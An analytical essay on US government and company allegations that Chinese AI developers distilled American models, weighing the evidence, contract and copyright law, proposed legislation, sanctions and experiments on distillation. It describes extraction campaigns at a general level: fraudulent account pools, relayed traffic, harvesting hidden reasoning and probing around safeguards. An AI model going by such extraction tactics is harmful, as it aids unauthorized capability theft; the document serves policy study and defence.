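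The agencies' passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the US models and skills that each company allegedly distilled. They give no account numbers or volumes for either company and don't explain how the agencies identified them. The agencies may hold intelligence they can't publish, so these omissions don't show that the charges are wrong, but readers can still check the dates.

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after both releases. But DeepSeek later released newer versions under both names, and the table shows the first one released after each US model.

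| US model in the advisory | Release | Next R1 or V3 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
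| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. The agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini by the first and GPT-4.1 nano by the second.

The original R1 and V3 can't have been distilled from Claude 3.7 or any later model. Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came too late for any version of R1, including the last, R1-0528. If "V3" includes V3.2, DeepSeek could have used all twelve models for one version or another, but the period of distillation would then have to run to the end of 2025, because Sonnet 4.5 was not yet available in mid-2025.

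The most likely explanation is careless drafting. Someone may have merged evidence of DeepSeek's use of US models over more than a year and attached it to the company's two best-known products. The merged list is some evidence that DeepSeek used those models, but it is almost useless as evidence about the version of R1 released in January 2025. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" could have been used for that version.

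The skills on the list also do not fit R1 especially well. They include legal work, creative writing and question answering, which are closer to the general examples in V3's fine-tuning data than to R1's competition mathematics.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But buying 6.4 billion tokens, one estimate of the size of R1's fine-tuning data, would have cost about $64,000 at GPT-4o's late-2024 list price of $10 per million output tokens, or roughly 1% of the published figure.

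The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. This suggests that the agencies listed models Moonshot had used without checking whether each use was unauthorized.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The advisory says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time, to train Kimi K3. Two months earlier, in July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had said that Moonshot drew on Fable for K3 and had built an internal platform for distilling US models on a large scale.

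Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a post on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He said Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which he joked would be a Guinness record.

This is a convincing answer to the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, because K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and nobody pretrains a model of that size in two weeks. It is less convincing against the charge that Moonshot used Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, which can be done in days.

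Moonshot's more formal denial has a similar gap. Li (李, 2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who heads the company's enterprise business, rejected rumours that K3 was a distilled model and credited its performance to original changes in architecture. Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. But a developer can invent a new architecture and still train it partly on another model's outputs. Li also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 publicly, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

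Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers complained about the lack of evidence for the charge. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop’s request for comment that month.

Anthropic should have the best view of Fable's traffic, but its September report gives the K3 charge little support. The report describes the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, in which Zhipu tried to collect the model's answers on cybersecurity and gave up when Fable's safeguards interfered. The passage on Moonshot does not mention Fable. The public evidence does not support the word "significant," although the report covers only selected cases and the agencies may know of something it left out, perhaps from a cloud provider's records.

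### The House report

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. In Finding 3, the committees wrote that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms are helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on.

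The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. These companies could explain why they use Chinese models, but they would not normally know how Alibaba or Moonshot trained the models. The committees' sources on distillation were classified briefings, conversations with frontier AI developers and the September advisory. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) likewise lists hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories as the report's sources.

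So Finding 3 is only partly independent of the earlier allegations. The developers who briefed the committees may be the ones who made the accusations, and the advisory's errors about dates had already appeared in print. The report's classified annex might contain better evidence, but outsiders can't give it weight without seeing it.

### The Chinese government's replies

China's ministries answered the advisory the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), so her answer hardly counts as a rebuttal of them.

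The Commerce Ministry was more combative, calling the charges groundless and threatening countermeasures if the US acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In May, a centre at Fudan University (2026) had also called distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

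The accusers don't dispute this. They object to fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use. Neither ministry addressed the specific claims about accounts, relayed customers or purchased transcripts.

### How much text was it?

CNAS tries to convert Anthropic's February count of 16 million exchanges into an amount of training data. It cites an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. It compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1's whole fine-tuning set contained 6.4 billion tokens. (DeepSeek's own averages give about 4.3 billion.) CNAS concludes that the extracted text would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three accused companies.

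The arithmetic doesn't support that. The whole of Lambert's estimate is 23 to 63 times R1's set, which is less than two orders of magnitude before any division. An equal three-way split would leave each company with 8 to 21 times R1's set. And the real split was far from equal. The three companies' separate counts add up to 16.55 million exchanges, and sharing out the tokens in proportion gives the following:

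| Company | Share of exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 78.5% | 118–314 | 18–49 |
| Moonshot | 20.5% | 31–82 | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek | 0.9% | 1.4–3.6 | 0.2–0.6 |

DeepSeek, which made R1, collected less text than R1's fine-tuning set contained. CNAS's comparison suggests that MiniMax collected a great deal of text but DeepSeek collected relatively little.

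These figures are rough because exchanges vary widely in length. Lambert's estimate implies an average of about 9,000 to 24,000 tokens per exchange. A request to grade an answer may get back a single number, whereas a coding agent may send a long file history with every request. Anthropic says that MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and agents, while DeepSeek's requests included grading, so the proportional method probably assigns DeepSeek too many tokens. The figures also depend on whether the estimate includes the prompts, which a student model doesn't learn to reproduce.

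In his Interconnects commentary on Anthropic's post, Lambert thought the volume attributed to DeepSeek was too small to matter much to its models. That was reasonable in February, but Anthropic's figure for 14 days in July is about 80 times larger. At the same average length, it would be between 110 and 290 billion tokens. Sceptics can therefore no longer cite a small volume, although an unknown part of the July traffic consisted of customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on.

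### What account records show

CNAS sorts the information available to a model's host into four kinds: the content of prompts, the identity behind the account, the network the requests come from, and behaviour over time. Together these can show that one operator controls hundreds of accounts, and can also show what it asks for and how much text it receives. When several kinds of information point to the same company, as Anthropic says they did for Moonshot, the attribution is probably sound.

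Attribution becomes less certain when requests pass through resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigns every request from a shared account to its main user will overcount that user's requests and miss another company's entirely.

Distillation can also leave no sign in the records. If SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic's logs of those conversations show ordinary people asking ordinary questions. Anthropic may also never see the traffic of customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, because Amazon promises them that it will not share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer.

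An API provider mostly can't see what happens to its model's text after delivery. It can sometimes find out more, as when engineers ask Claude to write the training pipeline, but a record of 12 million exchanges doesn't show which of them ended up in a student model's training set. No accuser has reported comparing its logs with a student's training files.

### Why nobody has measured the gain

CNAS explains that a researcher measuring how much distillation helped a particular model would train it twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. The researcher would need the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled text, which is scattered across several US companies' systems. Outsiders have none of these. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to later models that use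 teacher models in different ways.

Comparing the finished models doesn't settle the matter either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distilling the skills that are easiest to copy would produce this pattern, but so would spending limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS still thinks that the gain is large. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation brought them nothing. It also cites small experiments by Epoch AI, China's relative lack of companies that supply expert training data, and remarks by Chinese researchers about reliance on shortcuts. This evidence makes some benefit very likely, but it is weak evidence that the benefit is large, because a company will keep buying data that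 improves its model by a few per cent if the data is cheap enough.

Anthropic says its research found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but its September report gives no scores or details of the experiments. Lambert doubts that distillation explains most of the Chinese developers' progress, and Toner told the Senate much the same. Their view is compatible with nearly everything in the account records, including the very large totals from the summer of 2026. Such records cannot support the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, because they show only how much text was collected and not how much it contributed.

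## Contract terms and laws against training on outputs

Account records can show that a company collected a model's output. Whether the company was allowed to train on that output depends first on the account's contract terms. The main US developers all restrict such training, but most forbid less than their public complaints suggest.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from using output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. OpenAI has traditionally made exceptions for classifiers and similar tools that the customer keeps to itself, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models on its platform. OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain the same ban and separately prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from accessing Claude to build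 a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". The Google and xAI entries below describe those companies' terms as of 2025.

| Developer | Training that the terms forbid | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing competing models, with exceptions | The customer, who must also restrain its end users |
| Anthropic | Using Claude to build a competing product or model | The customer, who must also not help others do so |
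| Google, Gemini API | Developing competing models | The API customer |
| Google, general terms | Developing any machine-learning model from Google's AI-generated content | Anyone who uses the covered services |
| xAI | Developing competing models | The account holder |
| DeepSeek, R1 licence | None | Anyone who copies the model, who must keep the licence notice |

Only Google's general terms come close to banning all training on outputs. The others leave room for argument about what counts as competing. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its letters probably doesn't compete, while the developer of a general-purpose chatbot plainly does. The case of a university that releases an open-weight reasoning model for research is less clear.

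The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses also differ in what triggers a breach. If a company saves two years of ordinary customer-support conversations and then trains a rival chatbot on them, it breaches OpenAI's clause, which depends on how the customer uses the output. Anthropic's clause depends on why the customer accessed Claude, so the company could argue that it had no plan to build a rival at the time. Both clauses are broad enough to cover grading, because a developer who uses Claude as a grader is using it to build the student.

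DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1's weights under the MIT licence, a permissive licence common in open-source software, and stated that users may distill the model to train others. It also changed its API terms to let customers train on the outputs. Meta has allowed training on Llama's outputs since version 3.1, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama".

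A permissive licence covers only the rights of the company that grants it. If DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs in breach of contract, R1's MIT licence can't waive OpenAI's claim against DeepSeek. But a developer who distills R1 has made no agreement with OpenAI.

### Suing for breach of contract

That last point applies to data as well as models. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Hartford argues that because OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to users, they can publish it under an open licence, and others can then train competing models on it without being bound by OpenAI's restrictions. This is probably right for someone who innocently downloads a public dataset.

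US law generally lets a party to a contract sue an outsider who knowingly induced the other party to break it. If SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic would have to show that SenseTime knew of the restriction and caused the sellers to violate it. Anthropic would have an easier legal case against the sellers, because its terms also forbid customers to support "any third party's attempt" at the banned conduct, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service. But the sellers may have little money to recover.

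If the outputs were collected through fraudulent accounts, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant controlled them. The defendant would be entitled to examine the records offered as proof, and the plaintiff may not want to reveal how it detects distillation.

Damages are another obstacle. The account holder usually paid for the tokens, so the loss that matters to OpenAI or Anthropic is business lost to the student model. To recover that loss, they would have to prove that the defendant trained on the outputs and that the training made the student a stronger competitor, the two claims for which the public evidence is weakest. Even a plaintiff who won in California might struggle to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

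Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that such terms are legally much weaker than policymakers assume. When they wrote, in late 2024, model developers had suspended accounts but not sought damages or injunctions for breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still do not appear to have sued any of the developers they accuse of distillation.

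The closest thing to a test case is probably a suit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors. It alleges that a competitor, Pathway Medical, used a false professional identity to get access and then extracted the system's hidden instructions. The suit combined contract, trade secret and computer access claims. But hidden instructions are secret text that the company wrote itself, unlike the answers a model gives to paying customers.

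### Who owns the text

Copyright can bind third parties who never signed a contract, but US copyright probably doesn't cover most of the text produced in distillation. It requires a human author, and a typical distillation run consists of automated prompts and machine-written answers. A federal appeals court confirmed the requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Two months earlier, the Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone do not normally make the user the author of the output. Some courts elsewhere are more willing to recognize copyright in AI output. The Beijing Internet Court did so for an AI-generated image in 2023, but it gave the copyright to the user, which wouldn't help the model's owner.

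The developers have also given their customers most of the rights they might have had in the outputs. Anthropic's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, assign Anthropic's "right, title and interest (if any)" in the outputs to the customer. The assignment is subject to the customer's compliance with the terms, so a customer who distills Claude may lose those rights. But if the outputs have no copyright, Anthropic gets nothing back when the assignment fails.

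Henderson and Lemley think the lack of copyright may undermine the contract too. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, some state-law claims that are in effect copyright claims. A claim under a contract that forbids people to reuse text nobody owns looks similar. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California relied on preemption in dismissing X's claims against a company that scraped public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use, and would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

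In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone database, although it assumed that the listings had no copyright. The court reasoned that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright restricts everybody. An API customer who registers, accepts terms and pays resembles the buyer of that database more than someone who scrapes a public website. Courts remain divided on whether copyright law overrides such contracts, so OpenAI could win or lose on this point depending on where it sued.

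Preemption is also a weak defence against a claim that a user lied about their identity, because rules against false identities and access from unsupported countries do not depend on anyone owning the output. If Anthropic sues, I expect its claims about how the accounts were opened to be stronger than its claim that Claude's answers were used to train a competing model.

### Trade secrets and computer access

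To win under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer would have to identify information that has economic value because it is secret, show that it took reasonable steps to protect that information, and prove that the defendant obtained it by improper means such as deception. Ordinary answers don't meet the first requirement because the developer sells them to millions of people. A hidden chain of thought is a much better candidate, especially if the defendant used false accounts and bypassed protections to obtain it. The Act allows reverse engineering, so a defendant would argue that learning from a model's answers is reverse engineering.

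Some case law supports protecting a large collection even if its parts are public. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a competitor who used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes might have misappropriated a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote on the website. An exchange with Claude is similar in that nobody could reproduce the model's abilities from a single answer. But the quotes in *Compulife* came from an existing secret database, while a language model composes its answers on request.

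The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes access to a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. The Supreme Court narrowed the second prohibition in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who is allowed to access part of a system does not violate the Act by using the information there for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a competing model on the API's answers has therefore probably broken only a contract.

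A developer has a better case if it has already banned the company. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation when Power Ventures kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address. Under that precedent, OpenAI would not need to prove that DeepSeek trained on anything, but it would need to show that DeepSeek knew its permission had ended and came back through other accounts. It would also have to show a qualifying loss of at least $5,000, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion.

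The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the two Acts are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated extraction. That seems right in practice, although the statutes are more useful than the absence of lawsuits might suggest. The main obstacles are attribution and collection, and a new statute would not remove them.

### The dispute about fairness

Many people object to such accusations from companies that trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that questions about who ultimately owns the data in AI systems are fraught. In July, China's Commerce Ministry called the US position a double standard in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

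OpenAI has long argued that training its models on publicly available internet material is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The developers say that what they object to in distillation is fraud and broken agreements, and a web crawler can read a public page without either. Anthropic adds that customers who train on Claude's outputs to build direct competitors are using its infrastructure and investment to do so.

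The answer about fraud is sound, but the developers' own conduct is also open to criticism. In June 2025 a federal judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Many websites also forbid scraping in their terms. These facts don't make it lawful to open thousands of accounts under false names, but they do weaken the claim that only the developers respect other people's rules.

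The answer about investment is harder to defend consistently. Authors and newspapers also invested in their work, and they say AI companies used it to build competing products. The companies reply that a model learns from text and produces something new, but a Chinese developer can say the same of a student model trained on Claude's outputs. One possible distinction is how directly the new product competes with the old. A court considered this in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* in February 2025, when it rejected fair use for a company that had trained a legal search tool on summaries written for a rival service. However, newspapers can make that argument against OpenAI, just as OpenAI can make it against DeepSeek.

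China's Commerce Ministry also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. It named no companies and gave no evidence, and distilling an open-weight model such as R1 is usually permitted anyway. A closer parallel would be one American company distilling another's closed model. The policy debate mostly excludes this case by definition. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorized extraction for a foreign adversary, or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction, so a US developer that broke OpenAI's terms in the same way would not be covered. That distinction can be justified on national security grounds, but not as a general principle about stealing.

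### NSTM-4

The White House's formal policy on distillation is NSTM-4, a memorandum that Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026. It asserts that foreign entities, based mainly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its main commitments, which are to share information with US developers about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate their defences, work with industry on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

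The memorandum imposes no penalties and sets no standard of proof for imposing them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that the White House state which legal powers it intends to use. The memorandum's help with coordination may matter sooner than penalties. According to Just Security, developers share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows them to tell competitors, and one company's logs cover only part of a campaign that uses several companies' models.

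### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283 would go further. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). That attempt seems to have failed, since the amendment listed under his name in the House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the floor votes, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, concerns military technology for Australia and the United Kingdom. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

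As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets round technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls;
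- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- it violates terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train or improve another model.

The government would have to show why someone queried the model, but not that any training took place. It could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of queries, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic has offered this kind of evidence against MiniMax. The same kind of evidence would also fit some innocent customers, such as a company that benchmarks Claude heavily just before releasing its own model.

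The third condition would let a developer change what counts as an attack by editing its terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan on objections to the bill, describes proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. Both proposals seem sensible. Most of the published allegations involve fraudulent accounts, so the narrower definition would still cover them, but it would exclude a researcher who opened an account honestly and misread the terms.

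The definition also refers to "querying", so it probably would not cover a developer that bought existing transcripts or collected outputs from the web. The bill does cover people who knowingly supply accounts to get around geographic restrictions, but selling transcripts is not supplying an account.

The Secretary of State would have 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out attacks, and would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The bill as introduced sets no standard of proof for the list and gives the companies on it no hearing. It also forbids the Secretary to publish a model owner's confidential information without permission, so an accused company might be listed without ever seeing the logs used as evidence against it. Just Security is more favourable, arguing that a public report and regular updates would reveal more of the government's reasoning than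 existing sanctions procedures do.

Two penalties could follow. The President could, but would not have to, freeze a company's property within US jurisdiction under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A committee of several departments would have to vote on whether to add certain companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Read literally, the bill as introduced requires that vote only for attacks or assistance that take place after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not trigger a vote.

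A smaller bill is also in Congress. Its sponsors want the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies counter distillation, according to an October report by Johnson (2026), *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

### The Entity List and other sanctions

The Commerce Department needs no new law to use the Entity List, which restricts exports of US goods, software and technology to the companies on it. Under current regulations, the government needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A court would require far more evidence to find a breach of contract. The government could act on account records and intelligence without proving that anyone trained a model on the outputs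 or making the evidence public. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the list, the committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported in June that the committee had approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025 but the Commerce Department had not published it, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Lack of proof apparently did not cause the delay. The approval came before Anthropic and OpenAI made their allegations in February 2026. US officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of using shell companies to try to obtain advanced chips, so the listing may have had little to do with distillation.

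Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, so these listings did not concern distillation either. The department did not claim that any diversion had occurred, which shows that the government can list a company without proving that it diverted chips.

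Two of the companies that Anthropic accused in September were already on the U.S. Entity List for other reasons, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was still collecting Claude's reasoning in the summer of 2026. Being on the list can make chips harder to buy, but it doesn't stop a company from using an API through someone else's account.

IAPS also suggests sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. These would require more proof, because the law applies to foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets that threatens US security or the economy. The government would first have to establish that a model's outputs or hidden reasoning are trade secrets.

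For now, developers' own defences may be having more effect than any penalty. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 26 November that Zhipu's next flagship model was late, and quoted an unnamed source who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November could delay the model further, because it restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they have distilled anything.

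## Experiments on what a student model takes from its teacher

Researchers have measured the effect of distillation on smaller models by training the same model with and without a teacher's text. Students trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly picked up its style. In 2025, training on 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled a student's score on competition mathematics. Outsiders can't measure what distillation added to Alibaba's or Moonshot's flagship models.

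### Chat answers in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether models such as Alpaca and Vicuna were as good as they seemed. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. The workers rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

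The students did much worse on benchmarks. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models less accurate. Narrow imitation worked far better, closing seven of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT.

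The crowd workers were probably responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning, and the student with the most fine-tuning did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge and mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. If the teacher's answers contain facts that the student never learned, imitating them may train the student to guess.

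"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. That was a reasonable conclusion from experiments with weak base models and general chat, but it doesn't apply to strong base models trained on text chosen to teach a particular skill.

### What reasoning traces changed

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They sent about 59,000 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model through its API and collected its reasoning traces and answers. From these they chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

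The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. The teacher scored 60.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so these scores correspond to 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers. The first increase is large, but the remaining one-question gap between student and teacher is too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

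An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the training set to be correct, so the student can't have gained so much by memorizing correct solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen could already reason after pretraining, and that the traces taught it to do so at length. Their other runs fit this explanation. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours instead of seven and scored 53.3%, one question better than training on the 1,000 chosen examples. Training on 1,000 random examples scored only 36.7%, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

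*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. The student, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, was trained on fewer than 1,000 R1 solutions to old AIME problems, with no selection. The student outperformed open models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on larger sets of questions.

Newer closed models can also teach a much smaller student. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems:

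| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The untrained model's score of below 1% on GSM8K probably means that it often failed to answer in the required form, so the large gain after training probably overstates how much its reasoning improved. Some of the gain must also come from writing out any working before the answer. These baselines can't show how much of the gain depended on Claude or GPT and how much the student could have learned from anyone's worked solutions. On the harder MATH problems, training on Gemini's traces raised the student's score by less than one point over training on questions and answers alone.

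### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

A developer without a teacher can still use reinforcement learning, so the teacher's value is whatever it adds to that. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B. It gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples made for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results:

| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | Fine-tuning on R1's examples (%) |
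|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation produced higher scores than reinforcement learning alone on every test, though by less than three points on MATH-500, where reinforcement learning alone came close to the maximum. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which is appropriate for someone distilling a closed model through an API, because another company has paid to train the teacher.

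Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result. They trained a range of small models on the same questions by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning worked better in every case except one. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the difference in teachers. Imitation is worthwhile when the teacher can do things that the student would not discover for itself. Most of their students imitated a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, whereas R1 has 671 billion weights and was far ahead of anything a 32-billion-weight model could reach by its own trial and error.

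Javaheri and colleagues also combined the two methods, on models with up to three billion weights. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone. They attribute this to the fine-tuning loss, which is largest where the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote. Lowering this loss spreads the student's probability over many approaches, including some that lead to mistakes. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the approaches that work.

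A small calculation shows why the order matters. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that imitation raises $p$, the student's chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt, from 0.1% to 5%. The student still fails nearly every time, so its accuracy hardly changes. But in a group of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 1.6% to 56%. Reinforcement learning can then make correct attempts more likely, whereas before imitation very few groups would have contained a correct attempt to reinforce.

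Testing a student model right after fine-tuning can therefore understate the teacher's contribution. Commercial developers rarely stop at fine-tuning, so it is also harder to tell how much of a released model's performance comes from the teacher and how much from later training.

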